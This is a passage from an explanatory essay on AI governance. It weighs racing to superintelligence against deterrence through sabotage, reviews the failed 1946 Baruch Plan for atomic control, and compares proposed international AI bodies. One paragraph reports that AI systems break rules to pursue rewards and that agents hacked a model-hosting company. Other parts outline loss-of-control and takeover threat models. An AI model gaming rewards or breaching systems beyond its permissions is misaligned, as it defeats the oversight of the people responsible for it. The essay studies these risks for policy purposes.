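Supporters of racing reply that in an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could grow into a gap of many capability levels before rivals could copy anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that better algorithms could have this effect, especially if AI also helped the leader protect its secrets. But they add that a country has a decisive advantage only if people in that country still control the AI. Such rapid progress would leave very little time to check that they did.

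The main difficulty in the case for racing is that sudden progress in AI would make coming first matter much more, but would also make an attack and a loss of control more likely. If progress is gradual, a country that comes second can probably catch up, so there is less need to race. Racing would make the most sense if progress were fast enough to leave rivals behind but slow enough for the winner to manage, and nobody has shown that it will happen at such a speed.

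### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner answers that a country with a long lead can "cash in" part of it on safety work. The formula in *Racing to the Precipice* gives this some support. Racers can also argue that researchers need the most advanced models to learn how to control them, and that AI may eventually do much of that research. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

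Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing leaves less time at every stage. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation and use it for safety research before the next one replaces it. Safety tests also lose much of their value in a race, because finding that a model is dangerous helps only if the developer is then willing to stop.

The plan also needs a longer lead than the United States seems to have. If the best Chinese models are only four to eight months behind, the six-month pause Aschenbrenner imagines could use up most or all of the lead. Unreleased American models may be further ahead, but their developers would have to be confident of that before pausing.

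A country with a long lead might not use it well either. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes the American government would make safety an important goal. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether humans would control superintelligence. A government that had spent trillions of dollars to get ahead would also be tempted to keep going. It would have to stop just short of superintelligence, on the advice of researchers who might disagree about the danger.

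Loss of control means that an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and they can no longer stop it. It might harm people without hating them, by using resources that they need. Rendall and his co-authors say that current systems already break rules knowingly in pursuit of rewards. Their evidence includes reports on the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026. The incident is better evidence that AI systems can misbehave than that people would be unable to contain a superintelligence, which would be far more capable than those agents.

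Even an AI that did what its makers wanted could cause a catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list other dangers:

- A small group could use AI to seize power.
- A rival could start a war to prevent a country from getting AGI.
- Rapid disruption could cause several parts of society to break down together.
- Competition could lead people to hand over control to AI a little at a time.

Technical safety research alone can't prevent any of these risks. They also require laws, institutions and international agreements, which usually come slowly. The authors concede that some of the risks may offset one another. For instance, an AI that reliably obeys its owner is less likely to take over on its own, but more useful to a dictator.

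The danger of dictatorship matters especially to people who want to race to defend democracy. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI strong enough to dominate other countries would also let the few people who controlled it dominate their own, for example through a coup. Racing would make this harder to prevent because it encourages secrecy and leaves little time for public debate. Aschenbrenner wants Congress to oversee the programme, but Congress would struggle to restrain anyone who controlled such a system. Supporters of racing can still reply that an American programme with some oversight is better than a Chinese one with none. That reply is strongest if somebody is certain to build superintelligence soon, which advocates of a moratorium want to prevent.

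### Threatening sabotage instead

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence instead of racing. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to attack because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, any state that tried to build superintelligence on its own could expect rivals to disable the project. Rivals might start with secret sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and attack data centres physically as a last resort. Knowing this, no state would try. Hendrycks and his colleagues argue that such threats would cost much less than an all-out race and would be more likely to keep states safe.

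If "Superintelligence Strategy" is right about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), racing doesn't pay, because rivals would stop the leader before it won. The paper also shows why the leader might accept limits without trusting anyone. But the stand-off would be less stable than the nuclear one, because a state would have to judge when a rival's research had gone too far, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable.

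Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the proposal seriously but find several weaknesses. Even powerful states at war have rarely done severe, targeted damage through cyberattacks. AI companies will probably improve their security, and their AI systems could help them find and fix vulnerabilities. If sabotage stopped working, missile strikes would be the only option left, and a government that wrongly believed a data centre was training a superintelligence might start a nuclear war by bombing it.

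The threat to attack data centres works only on leaders who take superintelligence seriously. A government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy won't expect an attack, so it may provoke one without realising it. This is a practical problem for a stand-off with China, where most of the influential policy advisers reportedly doubt that AGI is near.

Sabotage would also only delay superintelligence. Chips and algorithms would keep improving, and eventually a developer might not need a huge data centre that a rival could find and attack. In the meantime, states might train their AI systems to seek power over rivals, which could make the systems more dangerous to everyone. But a delay would also give researchers and diplomats more time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are therefore undecided about deterrence but firmly support cooperation.

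A supporter of racing would probably answer that the United States should protect its data centres so well that nobody could sabotage them. But that would remove the cheap and relatively safe forms of attack, leaving a frightened rival to choose between giving in and using missiles.

### What if the rival races anyway?

A state can rationally build superintelligence even if it thinks the result might kill everyone, as Katzke and Futerman show with an example. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance that they would lose control of a superintelligence if they built one. They also see a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, which they consider just as bad. They will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

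The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, recalled the fear that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect modern officials to be less cautious, and fear they could accept a risk of more than 10% if the alternative was to fall behind.

In this example, an agreement would need to bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%, but not to zero. Its success would depend partly on whether the two countries could check each other's compliance, and partly on whether the United States itself raced, since that would make China more likely to race too.

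Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and the public evidence about China supports them. But a government has to act before it is certain. It could hold back for as long as its rival did, while keeping the ability to resume. A supporter of racing would object that resuming takes time, and that a rival's secret programme could get ahead in the meantime. How much this matters depends again on whether a lead of a few months would be decisive.

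An agreement between the United States and China might not be enough either. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most could not have competed with the leading companies, but cheaper computing could eventually change that. If developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. A careless developer could still build a dangerous system after a responsible country had won the race, although supporters of racing can use this risk to argue that such a country must get there first.

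Another option is to prepare for AGI without trying to win the race or slow it down. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces. This would suit a government that trusts neither treaties nor forecasts of a decisive advantage, because the defences would be useful whoever reached AGI first. They would probably help much less if a rival built a superintelligence and then lost control of it.

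## What happened when states tried to put atomic energy under international control?

Holding back benefits a country only if its rivals agree to hold back too. In 1946 the two strongest countries, the United States and the Soviet Union, tried to reach such an agreement on atomic energy. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up to an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the terms, and each country went on with its own programme. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the attempt for lessons about newer technologies such as AI. They warn that historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet side.

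### From Bohr's appeal to a UN commission

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised the idea of international control while the bomb was still being built. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on controlling atomic energy. Bohr wanted a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security. He didn't say how anyone would check compliance, or what would happen to existing plants and weapons. Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but the president mainly wondered whether Bohr was a security risk.

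That September Vannevar Bush and his fellow science administrator James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years. They suggested sharing the science and letting an international organisation carry out inspections. But because of wartime secrecy, hardly anyone worked on international control until after Hiroshima. Some early ideas were poor. For example, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought for a time that the Soviet Union might liberalise its government in return for atomic information.

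In November 1945 Bush proposed that countries first share basic science and then accept inspections, after which the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had taken a harder line, but he adopted a version of Bush's plan after finding that the bomb gave him little leverage over the Soviets. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up the following month.

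### What the authority would have owned

Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, to work out an American position. Consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of the resulting Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which was finished in March 1946.

The consultants believed that inspections alone would not be enough. If countries kept their own enrichment plants and merely promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to judge what each plant was for. They proposed instead that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, should do all the dangerous work itself. Any country that enriched uranium on its own would then be breaking the rules, whatever its reasons. The authority would have had three kinds of power:

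- **Ownership:** It would own and run the world's uranium mines, refineries and plants for making bomb fuel, including Oak Ridge and Hanford, as well as some reactors.
- **Research:** It would run large laboratories and study both the peaceful and the military uses of atomic energy.
- **Licensing and inspection:** Countries could run their own power stations on fuel from the authority, which would license and inspect them.

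The authority would spread its plants across several countries in a "strategic balance". If the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would end up with all of them.

The plan relied heavily on denaturing, in which the authority would mix the fuel for power stations with another isotope so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it. The consultants admitted that a country with enough skill and equipment could reverse the process. Leslie Groves and several scientists attacked the idea as soon as the report came out, and they were right, because denaturing never worked as the consultants had hoped.

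The United States would have given up its advantages in stages, first sharing information about its atomic facilities, then transferring the facilities, and finally handing over its bombs. The consultants set no date for it to stop making bombs and didn't say whether the authority would destroy or keep the existing ones. Zaidi and Dafoe think this vagueness was probably deliberate, since some Americans wanted the bombs destroyed and others wanted the UN to use them against aggressors.

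### Two plans that neither side could accept

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposal and changed it substantially. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan five days later.

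| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The authority owns and runs them | Private industry runs them under the authority's licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Given up in the last stage | Kept through most of the process, which starts with a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
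| Punishment for cheating | No immediate penalties | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly including atomic attack | Left to each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not addressed | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

The original report relied on openness and cooperation rather than quick punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, so it could work only if the two powers got along. Baruch's version was tougher on violators but gave the Soviet Union more reason to fear the authority. Gromyko wanted the United States to disarm almost at once, with no strong system for detecting secret bomb programs elsewhere. Historians doubt that Moscow expected him to succeed.

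By mid-1946 Truman's administration had lost whatever hope it had for international control. The American and Soviet governments kept talking mainly for propaganda, though the Soviets also hoped to learn about the American programme. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

### Why did it fail?

The order of the steps gave the Soviet Union an obvious reason to refuse. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages: the Americans didn't know how far Soviet research had got or how much uranium the Soviets had. Baruch wanted them to reveal both first. The United States could then have abandoned the plan, keeping both the information and its bombs.

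*Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (Boudreaux et al., 2025), a RAND study that Hatz reviews, concludes that the Soviets saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. It argues that a proposal to lock in one country's lead in AI would look just as unfair to its rivals. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's idea of offering China terms once the United States is sure to win, because the Soviets refused Baruch's terms even though the United States had a monopoly on the bomb. Aschenbrenner could answer that the Soviets were free to refuse because they could still build a bomb of their own, whereas a country facing a superintelligence might not have that choice.

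A fairer sequence might not have satisfied Stalin either. He had fully committed to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. It was also hard to find a sequence safe for both countries, because if the United States had disarmed first, it would have lost its main answer to the much larger Soviet army in Europe.

Better diplomacy could not easily have solved the problem of inspection. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspections that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. Inspectors would have learned where the Soviet plants were, and American bomber crews could have used the same information. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand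 Russell made a similar case in a speech, according to a member of the audience. The United States never attacked, partly because its planners had great difficulty choosing targets. Stalin also feared that foreign inspectors would weaken his hold on the country.

The veto took up much of the public argument but mattered less. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all noted that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, regardless of the Security Council's rules. Baruch had told Americans so often that the veto was essential to the dispute that he could hardly compromise on it. The Soviets had a more practical reason to keep the veto, since it would have protected them from being outvoted on how the control authority worked. The United States and its allies dominated the UN, and one Soviet adviser expected the authority to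 be American in all but name.

Secrecy was harmful mostly because it kept Americans ignorant. In January 1946 military planners assumed they could use 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. Many people believed in a single "atomic secret" that negotiators might give away, and few listened when scientists explained that there wasn't one. Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Officials who shared his confidence had overestimated the German programme during the war and now underestimated the Soviet one. They expected the monopoly to last for years and saw little urgency in trading it away.

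Meanwhile the two governments were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the discovery of Soviet spies gave opponents of sharing another argument. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes. They think clearer policymaking would not have saved the plan, and that success would have needed very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough military equality between the two countries. They seem to be right about Stalin, as far as the limited Soviet evidence goes. But neither government ever offered terms that spread the risks evenly, so we can't tell from the record how a more balanced plan would have fared.

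### The weaker controls that came later

The UN disbanded its atomic commission in 1952, as the forum post *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan* notes. President Eisenhower proposed a more modest bargain the next year. Countries would get help with nuclear power if they accepted checks that they were not using it to make weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 to carry out that bargain.

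The agency has far less power than the authority Oppenheimer's group had imagined. Countries keep their own mines, reactors and enrichment plants. They declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations against their own measurements. Between visits, the agency uses cameras and seals to detect tampering. These checks work much better at declared sites than at hidden ones. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while under the agency's safeguards. The agency then drew up an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice, but each country decides whether to sign it.

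Inspectors cannot force their way into a country, and the agency cannot punish one that cheats. Its board can report the case to the Security Council, where the five permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish. The agency has survived partly because it requires much less of those five countries than Baruch's plan would have.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 gave the inspectors a much larger job. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, had expected that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. The United States and the Soviet Union disliked that prospect, and serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965. Under the treaty, members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA safeguards. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could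 keep their weapons, but any of them that joined had to promise not to give weapons to others and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All members could share in peaceful nuclear technology.

Of the eight countries on McNamara's list, China, India and Israel have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built a few and dismantled them, while Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden never built any. The treaty only partly explains why these five have none, because American protection also gave some of them less need for a bomb. The treaty also has gaps, since India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and a member can leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

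Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like and see a benefit in restraint.

The NPT also complicates the point about fairness, because it protected the advantage of five countries over everyone else, but the Soviet Union was now one of the five. An unequal agreement can evidently last if the countries able to wreck it gain from it. A deal in which the United States and China jointly restrained others would therefore have a better precedent than one that kept China permanently behind.

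### Was late, partial control good enough?

Backovsky and Bryson, in their article for the think tank CIRSD, describe the result as decades of "widely effective global governance of nuclear technology". That is fair if the aim was to limit the number of countries with the bomb, but much less so if it was to limit the number of bombs, which rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The first limits on American and Soviet strategic weapons came only in 1972. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan*, published that year, examined the 1946 failure for lessons that might help in the next round of talks.

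New START, the last nuclear arms pact between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. Kingston Reif, quoted in RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power*, warned that both countries might now plan for the worst or deploy more weapons.

The failure of the Baruch Plan in 1946 did not rule out useful agreements later, but the NPT came 22 years afterward, and the world had to get through the Cuban Missile Crisis first. Governments might get a similar second chance with AI if it develops gradually, but perhaps not if superintelligence arrives suddenly.

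The American government adopted a plan for an international monopoly less than a year after Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe think such a radical idea was able to become official policy because the bomb was shocking and the war had just discredited ordinary politics. AI has not yet caused a disaster on that scale, so its dangers are easier to dispute.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, concludes that nuclear-style control may suit AI that is seriously dangerous, expensive to acquire and use, and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. These conditions fit a giant data centre much better than a model anyone can download. The failure of denaturing also shows people designing rules for AI the risk of relying on an unproven method. Oppenheimer's consultants needed a way to make civilian fuel safe to hand out, and they built their plan around denaturing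 before anyone had shown it would work.

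## What kinds of transnational body have been proposed?

Researchers' proposals range from a panel of scientists that writes reports to a single laboratory with the exclusive right to build advanced AI. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published before ChatGPT's release, called for an international organisation that would begin as a forum for debate and could later make binding rules. The designs below all date from 2023 or later. There are many others, and one footnote in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists about ten works, including proposals for a framework convention and for a worldwide cap on computing power.

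Some proposed bodies would only set rules for the race to build superintelligence, such as common safety standards, and companies could keep competing under them, much as airlines do. Others would end the race, for example by giving one laboratory the sole right to build the most capable models.

### Five jobs for an international body

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, list eight functions that an international body could perform and group them into four possible institutions. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, sorts the proposals into seven models. The two lists overlap a lot, and most of what they contain comes down to five jobs:

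- Build scientific consensus: experts assess what AI can do and how dangerous it is, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate.
- Set standards: countries agree on safety rules and help each other apply them, as they do for aircraft.
- Inspect and enforce: officials check whether countries or companies follow the rules, and may control who gets advanced chips.
- Share benefits: a fund or partnership gets AI to poorer countries, as Gavi does with vaccines.
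- Do research jointly: governments pool money, scientists and computing power, as they do at CERN, the European particle physics centre.

The review also includes emergency response, which is missing from the other list.

A scientific panel would be the easiest of these to create, because it would have no power over anyone. But Ho and colleagues doubt that it could produce a real consensus. The IPCC assessment they cite drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and there was far less research on the risks of advanced AI. If governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, the panel would be vulnerable to political influence because it would lack well-established science to rely on.

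Sharing benefits would be difficult because the most useful systems may also be the most dangerous to hand out, and because access alone does little for a country without reliable internet or trained people. However, a promise of access could persuade countries to accept strict rules, so many of the larger designs include one.

Several of the people who wrote the 2023 paper worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that any serious regulator would have to oversee. This is a reason to read the paper carefully, though it gives the drawbacks of every option and doesn't recommend one.

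### Inspectors on the atomic model

In 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, suggested an international agency for superintelligence like the IAEA. Countries would join by treaty and presumably pay for it. A company could still train a new model in its own data centre, but international inspectors would check that the work stayed within agreed limits.

Outside inspectors are more credible than a country's own. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared them to lift inspectors, since people would not be very reassured by a sign saying that the building's owner had checked the lift himself.

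*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons why the atomic model would work less well for AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors verify the claims only of countries without nuclear weapons. AI inspectors would work mostly in the United States and China, the countries best able to refuse them. The IAEA also refers violations to the UN Security Council, where decisions are slow and political and both countries have a veto.

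The nuclear powers also had a common interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else. Powerful countries so far agree less about AI, and some might use inspections to learn how a rival's best companies work. The IAEA faced a similar problem after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme and the agency began to use intelligence from member states. It limited how many of its staff saw the material and let governments brief its director privately. Trager and colleagues think such precautions would help an AI agency but wouldn't persuade companies to reveal everything.

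### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would inspect regulators, so as to keep foreign inspectors away from the leading companies. It would check whether each country had adopted minimum safety standards and could enforce them, and it would certify the countries that passed.

Civil aviation already works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards and audits national authorities, and countries can bar flights from countries that don't meet the standards. In the AI version, certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

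A country might have to write both bans into its own law before it could get a certificate. A common weakness of treaties is that punishing a violator takes effort and every government hopes another will do it. With the bans in law, the punishment would happen automatically unless governments agreed to prevent it. But if one very large market left, other countries might drop their bans too.

Imagine that an American company wants to train a model called Heron, using 10²⁶ computing operations. That is 100 times the level at which Trager and colleagues suggested that licensing might begin. If the United States had joined and been certified, the process would go roughly like this:

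1. The company gets a licence to train large models by showing that it has good security and has followed the rules before.
2. Before training Heron, it tells the American regulator which data, methods and chips it will use. The company or an outside evaluator assesses the risks.
3. The company rents chips from a licensed data centre, which must turn away unlicensed companies and projects. The regulator checks that the training really happens on the chips the company named.
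4. The regulator sets conditions for release, such as protection against theft and against customers removing Heron's safeguards.
5. The company sells Heron in other certified countries.

The organisation would look only at how well the American regulator did its job, so no international official would need to examine Heron. If the regulator let dangerous models through, the organisation could withdraw the country's certificate, and American companies would lose foreign customers.

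The threat would work well against a small country that wanted to sell AI abroad, but much less well against the United States, which supplies many of the models and designs most of the chips that other members would want. In aviation, too, the United States runs its own assessments of foreign regulators alongside the UN agency's audits.

Countries would pay for their own regulators, and the international organisation could monitor companies in countries that couldn't afford one. Aviation offers a precedent for this kind of help. After the UN's aviation agency audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train local staff.

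A few like-minded countries could start the system and let others join later. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on its structure within six months of a global summit. Their proposal would give countries with leading AI industries more say, as the IAEA does with advanced nuclear countries, while keeping seats for all other countries.

Setting the standards would be harder than setting up the organisation. The suggested licensing thresholds were 10²⁴ operations for training a model and about 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, 1,000 of them would perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month. A company could try to avoid both thresholds by splitting the work between smaller centres. If it found a way to make training ten times more efficient, it could also build a much more capable model without exceeding the training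 threshold. Regulators would need to know about the discovery to adjust the threshold, but the company would want to keep it secret.

The largest gap in the design is that it covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues leave out systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence agencies, because they expect military agreements to take longer. The rules would therefore not cover a secret government programme to build superintelligence, which is what advocates of racing fear most. Two Microsoft employees worked on the proposal, which would suit a large company better than a ban would. It could also save companies money by replacing different national rules with common ones.

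Under certification, countries and companies could still race to be first, but none could gain an advantage by dropping below the minimum standard. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, this would be like requiring a minimum safety level from every team.

### A shared laboratory like CERN

People who call for a "CERN for AI" may want either a laboratory that studies safety or one that builds frontier models. Ho and colleagues describe the first kind. Their AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models. Any country willing to contribute could join, and governments would presumably pay most of the cost, as they do at CERN.

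This laboratory would have no authority over Heron. The company would train the model as before, and the scientists could study it only if the company let them. Ho and colleagues worry about this, and about taking safety researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced systems.

Countries might also be reluctant to share their work. Hatz reviews Jeffrey Ding's work on American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information. A joint AI laboratory might therefore begin with methods that reveal little about how a country's best models work.

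A laboratory that built its own frontier models would need far more money, and it would be one more competitor unless governments stopped companies from building similar systems. Ho and colleagues suggest it might still make the race less intense, because everyone else would be less afraid of falling behind if a neutral group of countries had powerful AI of its own.

### One laboratory with a monopoly

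In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose a consortium that would run the only laboratory in the world allowed to train models using more than a set amount of computation. They put that limit at 10²⁴ operations in 2023. *Taking control* (2023), by Miotti and Akash Wasil, combines the same consortium with a global cap on computing power. They argue that with no competitors, the consortium's scientists could study how to control powerful AI without rushing.

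Heron would be illegal under this system. If the company tried to rent the chips, the cloud provider would have to refuse. The company could still make narrower products, such as software that reads medical scans or detects fraud.

The consortium's own scientists would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to make them provably safe. If they succeeded, they would move on to slightly more capable models; otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first results would probably be scientific discoveries, such as new medical treatments, which the consortium could share with all its members at little cost. The scientists might later build a general system like Heron.

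Any country could join the consortium, and the members would support it collectively, but few of them would have access to its most sensitive research. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that including everyone conflicts with keeping the work secure. They suggest that many countries join the ban but only a few join the laboratory, which might be located in a neutral country such as Singapore.

The consortium closely resembles the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, except that Oppenheimer's group would have spread the authority's plants across several countries. A single AI laboratory would be a more tempting target for theft or a takeover. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a network of up to ten laboratories as an alternative, though this would make secrets harder to protect. Their main evidence that a laboratory can keep secrets is the Manhattan Project, which is a poor example because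 Soviet spies stole important secrets from it.

The plan also depends on scientists finding ways to prove that powerful AI is safe. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for the safer designs they have in mind. Oppenheimer's group similarly relied on denaturing, which did not work as they had hoped. This would be less of a problem for the consortium, because its rules would require it to stop if nobody could prove that a model was safe. But its members might not be willing to wait decades for that proof.

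Keeping the monopoly would become harder every year. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model of a given quality falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 would cost $1 million in 2027. The consortium could keep lowering the limit but would then have to police many more companies and eventually universities. Its members would also have to track advanced chips and deny them to countries that stayed out.

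Hausenloy and colleagues don't discuss whether governments would agree to any of this. They imagine the United States and a few other countries banning large training runs at home first and then turning those bans into a treaty.

### A consortium like Intelsat

In the 1960s the United States could have built a satellite communications network alone, but it chose to share ownership with its allies through an organisation called Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is in some respects a better precedent for AGI than CERN or the Manhattan Project, because satellites were valuable both commercially and strategically.

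Intelsat's founders were the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. They provided the capital, paid to use the satellites, and received a return on their investment and access to the technology. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. If a consortium built Heron this way, the members would vote to go ahead, and companies such as OpenAI and Google might compete for the contract.

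The voting rules gave the United States control but didn't let it make every decision alone. Each country's votes depended on how much it was expected to use the system, so the United States started with 60.1%. Fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5%, so the United States needed support from at least some of the Europeans. For some of those decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members still disagreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but couldn't block them if those three countries voted with the United States.

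Intelsat was also quick to set up. Congress passed the necessary law in August 1962, and the founders signed their agreement two years later. By 1969 the satellites covered every continent. The negotiations moved fast because the United States kept them small and left the hardest questions for later. It avoided the UN, partly because it thought the Soviet Union might deliberately delay the talks. In return, it had to promise to renegotiate, and from 1973 new rules capped the American share of the vote at 40%.

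An American president might accept such terms, but AI would be harder to share than satellites. It will probably matter much more to armed forces, so the United States might refuse to give foreigners the technology. Forethought suggests limiting full access to a few founding countries, perhaps the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The allies would have more bargaining power this time, because the most advanced chips come from Taiwan and depend on Dutch machines. This gives the United States a reason to cooperate but could slow the negotiations.

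Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that an international project should have a monopoly on AGI development. The proposal would ban frontier training outside the project and give the United States 52% of the votes. Sharing control is meant to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship than it would be under an all-American project.

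China is the biggest problem for this design. The Soviet Union set up a rival to Intelsat in 1971, but it stayed small. The Soviets were behind in satellite communications and had little need for an international network. China has much more reason to compete in AI, and its best models are only months behind. Chinese leaders could see a monopoly shared among American allies as a Manhattan Project with more members. Forethought acknowledges that bringing in China could reduce racing and the risk of war, but a larger group would take longer to agree and have more trouble protecting secrets.

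### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) borrows from the bargain in Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. The United States and its democratic allies would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and together restricting the supply of chips and other essential inputs to countries that didn't take part.

This is more an agreement than an organisation, so it could start without a new headquarters or a large staff. Heron would have to satisfy the American regulator, as it would under certification. Its developer could then sell it to the other members, and some of the benefits would go to poorer countries that accepted the rules. The members would presumably have to pay for that help, which could become expensive if AI turned out to be as valuable as they hoped.

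The chip restrictions would give countries a reason to join, but they would also make the group look like rich countries protecting their lead. Hatz notes that critics make the same complaint about the nuclear regime. China already faces American chip controls and would have little reason to see the new ones as neutral. Chips for Peace might therefore persuade a country such as Brazil or Indonesia to adopt safety rules without slowing China down.

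### A treaty against superintelligence

A prohibition treaty would stop everyone, including an international laboratory, from building superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs. People could keep using existing, safe AI, and the ban would last until development could continue without catastrophic risks.

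If Heron were above the computing limit, nobody would be allowed to train it. The treaty would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. A computing limit alone wouldn't be enough, because better methods would let people build more dangerous systems with the same number of chips. But governments would have to decide which ideas scientists may not pursue, and ideas are much easier to hide than data centres. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

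Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would begin with national laws and follow them with international agreements. In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), he argues for preventing AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. He would cap the computing power used to train and run models, partly through controls built into the chips. Developers of the most dangerous systems would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence.

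Aguirre argues that companies could still make plenty of money from "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable but stays under human control. Many people would probably find this more attractive than a simple ban. But autonomy, generality and intelligence all come in degrees. A company could make a tool slightly more independent each year, and customers would often welcome this. Regulators would have to stop the company at some point, even if no single step seemed dangerous.

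Countries have less to argue about under a prohibition than in a shared laboratory, because they don't need to divide up votes, contracts or control of a finished superintelligence. They also have less to gain by joining, because the main benefit is avoiding a disaster, which matters only to governments that think one is likely.

### How the designs compare

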